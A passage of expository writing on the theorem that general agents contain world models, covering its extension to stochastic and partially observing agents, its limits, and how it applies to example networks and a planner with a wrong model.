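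*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that observe only part of the state and to agents that choose at random. For agents that choose at random, δ has to be below one half, because an agent could toss a coin between the two bets and achieve at least half the best possible chance of success without any knowledge of the environment.

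The theorem does not conflict with the earlier failures, because it requires competence at goals that involve specific actions in specific states, including actions that the behaviour policy never took. The orbit network pursues no goals, and its record contains no actions. The taxi networks come closer to meeting the requirement, since they can reach thousands of destinations, but each destination is a single subgoal, and the networks trained on efficient routes often fail after a detour. The old controller reliably brings the cart to the middle of the track, but this is only one goal. A planner that used the hard-wired model would choose wrongly between the two goals above.

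The theorem depends only on behaviour, so an agent with a complete table also counts as having a world model. It shows that the agent's choices contain the information, but not that the agent uses a model to plan. The original record also cannot establish that an agent is competent at all these goals, because some of them depend on untried actions.

The method can still be useful when an agent's model is wrong. Richens and colleagues show that if an agent's choices are nearly optimal according to its own model, the same questions recover that model instead of the true one. Asking them of a planner with the hard-wired model would recover its prediction that moving left from 2 leads to 3.
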